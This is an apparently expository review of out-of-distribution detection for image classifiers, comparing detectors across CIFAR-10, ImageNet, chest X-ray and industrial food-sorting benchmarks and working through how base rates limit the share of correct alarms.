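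Yang and colleagues expanded the CIFAR-10 test with corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. MSP scored 71.6% on the near-OOD sets, compared with 88.0% in the standard test by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests used the same type of network but somewhat different images, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of the added images.

Yang and colleagues also tried a score that uses only the means and standard deviations of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. On the standard digit test, it reached 99.8% against printed letters and 99.9% against clothing, better than MSP on both. A detector can therefore get nearly perfect results on that test with almost no information about what the images show.

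Their own method, SEM, subtracts this style score from a score based on the network's final features:

SEM(x) = log p(final features) − log p(first-layer style)

A low SEM value marks an image as OOD. SEM reached 96.7% against printed letters on the full-spectrum digit test, but its 75.7% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets was only about four points better than MSP. On ImageNet, the best near-OOD result Zhang and colleagues found was 69.7%, from a network trained on randomly distorted images.

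For one full-spectrum test, Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a Spanish image bank and added 375 X-rays from two other sources to the in-distribution group. MSP had an AUROC of 32.1% against bone X-rays and 11.3% against CT scans, so the network was usually more confident about these images than about the chest X-rays. SEM had AUROCs of 95.0% and 99.5%.

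SEM did not succeed on every OOD set. It scored 52.5% against ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, close to chance, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 77.1%. The paper gives no standard version of the X-ray test, so it is unclear how much the other hospitals contributed to MSP's failure. None of the OOD sets represents a new lung disease, which would be a more serious test of a diagnostic system.

### Uncertainty and distance as signs of novelty

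Li and colleagues argue that density models measure the wrong quantity for detection, and that detectors built on classifiers do too. MSP and similar scores measure how unsure a network is about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, rather than the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

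In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then shown dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. In another experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

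These examples exaggerate the problem for CIFAR-10 as a whole, because a classifier with ten classes has to learn many more distinctions than one with two or three. In Ahmed and Courville's tests, a network trained on cats and eight other classes detected held-out dogs with an average precision of 25.4%, which is poor but clearly better than the 10% chance level.

The argument also holds at a larger scale. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 14 ImageNet networks with three OOD sets, and it missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images when the threshold kept 95% of ID images. Uncertainty can also cause a detector to mistake ID images for OOD ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several trained classes, which makes a network unsure although nothing in them is new. MSP and similar scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

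One of their examples is less convincing. They report that detectors do no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, but many of those images show zebras, which a good detector should accept.

One experiment estimated how much of the error in feature-based methods is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on features from ID and OOD images, with the correct labels. The classifier's remaining error was taken as a limit for any detector that uses those features. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised Mahalanobis's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the useful directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

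Some of the remaining error may be reducible. A detector with a curved boundary could separate groups that a linear classifier can't, and the network's earlier layers may contain information missing from its final features.

### Proposed remedies

Bigger models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's miss rate was 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. With DINOv2's features, the linear classifier trained with OOD labels still had an AUROC more than five points below perfect.

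Zhang and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar trend. In their tests, a smaller DINOv2 beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every detection setting, including the full-spectrum ones. The two conclusions are compatible, because a score can improve steadily and be useful without measuring novelty itself. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training on many classes generally helps.

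They are more critical of Outlier Exposure. When they applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, with TIN-597 as the outliers, detection improved on most of the usual test sets, though not on MNIST. But the classifier became less robust, with accuracy falling by over 10% on covariate-shifted pictures of the ten classes.

The choice of outliers may explain part of this loss. TIN-597 consists of ImageNet photographs, and two of the three shifted test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, also contain them. The network may have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph, whatever it shows. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third set consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure with the same outliers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test images by only 0.4 points.

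Adding a "something else" class worked only for outliers similar to those in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They also question methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. This uncertainty would vanish with unlimited training data, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. They modelled uncertainty only in the network's last layer, so the result may not apply equally to ensembles of separately trained networks.

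### A test from industrial sorting

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, built a benchmark for one application, food sorting. They dropped objects past a camera in a prototype sorting machine and collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes. Every image has the same lighting and blue background, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different camera.

They trained classifiers for four tasks: distinguishing 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 foods. They used images of other foods as near-OOD data and images of non-food objects, such as glass and stones, as far-OOD data. The classifiers were 93 to 96% accurate, about as accurate as an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

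The table compares their results, averaged over two types of network and all four tasks, with the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of non-food objects that a detector accepts when it keeps 95% or 99% of the good food. All figures are in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC | Food, near-OOD AUROC | Non-food accepted at 95% | Non-food accepted at 99% |
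|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 79.9 | 60.7 | 82.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 77.6 | 48.6 | 69.8 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 84.3 | 33.6 | 57.9 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 85.5 | 32.4 | 56.6 |
| Gram matrices | 58.7 | 88.1 | 19.8 | 36.9 |

The Gram-matrix detector was one of the worst on CIFAR-10 but the best in this comparison. Part of this reversal may be due to the software, because Krumpl and colleagues used a modified version of the method. The detector still made strange mistakes on the almond task, where it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

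CIFAR-10 was still more useful for choosing between detectors than its reputation suggests. The two studies share 17 detectors, excluding ASH, of which they use different versions. These detectors' near-OOD rankings on CIFAR-10 and on the food images have a rank correlation of 0.46, or 0.71 without the Gram-matrix detector. The same calculation gives −0.06 for ImageNet and −0.10 for CIFAR-100.

These figures are imprecise because so few detectors were tested, and 0.46 is compatible with no relationship. But they are evidence against the assumption that a larger benchmark is always a better guide to practice. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that their uniform images produce orderly features, which favours detectors such as KNN and ViM, while methods developed on ImageNet suit more varied scenes. CIFAR-10 may also be closer to a sorting machine's task than ImageNet is, because it has few classes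 and one prominent object per picture.

The absolute scores transferred less well. MSP's AUROC was eight points lower on the food images than on CIFAR-10, and it accepted most non-food objects even at the more lenient threshold.

### Benchmarks and deployed systems

The sorting images are close to real use, but they are still a benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues ran one class at a time through a prototype, cleaned the machine between classes and removed doubtful images. A working machine would receive mixed material, dust and touching objects, and the foreign objects would be whatever had fallen into the harvest. The chest X-ray test likewise combines existing collections and does not follow the patients a hospital sees each day.

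To study a deployed detector, researchers would have to record its alarms over weeks or months, check them, and also inspect a sample of the images it accepted. They would learn how often anomalies occur, what they look like and whether staff act on the warnings. A benchmark can't provide this information, because its makers decide which outliers to include and how many. Such studies may be scarce partly because few detectors are in routine use. Krumpl and colleagues write that current methods are not yet reliable enough for that.

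### How many alarms would be correct

The frequency of anomalies matters as much as the detector's error rates. If a share π of all images is anomalous, and the detector catches a share t of these while wrongly flagging a share f of the normal images, then:

share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues could detect 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images while wrongly flagging 9.5% of in-distribution (ID) images. At their ratio of one OOD image to five ID images, a set of 1,000 OOD and 5,000 ID images would produce 950 correct alarms and 475 false ones, so 67% of alarms would be correct.

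Now suppose that one image in 1,000 is anomalous. Out of a million images, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 anomalies but also flags 94,905 normal images. Only about 1% of the alarms are correct, even though the detector and its AUROC are the same in both cases.

The real share of correct alarms could easily be lower. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, the false alarm rate was 28.0%. If the anomalies in use are new objects like those, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues' rates also assume a threshold chosen using the test outliers. Blurred or badly lit pictures of known objects would cause more false alarms.

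A developer can set the threshold with normal images instead, but the usual choice, keeping 95% of them, causes the same problem. It fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. If one image in 1,000 is an anomaly, only 2% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every anomaly. Krumpl and colleagues recommend also reporting results with 99% of normal images kept, because throwing away 5% of good products is usually unacceptable in industry.

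Suppose that one object in 1,000 on a food-sorting line is not food. At that stricter setting, a machine with the Gram-matrix detector's average rates would remove 631 of the 1,000 foreign objects in a million items, along with 9,990 pieces of good food, and leave 369 foreign objects in the product.

Whether it is acceptable for only 1% of alarms to be correct depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A biologist searching a million photographs for new species would save a great deal of work by checking only the 96,000 or so that raised alarms, and would still find 95% of the new ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be impossible to drive, because 99% of the alarms would be false.

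If one image in 1,000 is an anomaly, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies would need a false alarm rate of about 0.095% for half of its alarms to be correct. That is a hundredth of the rate for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it would mean nine or ten false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.
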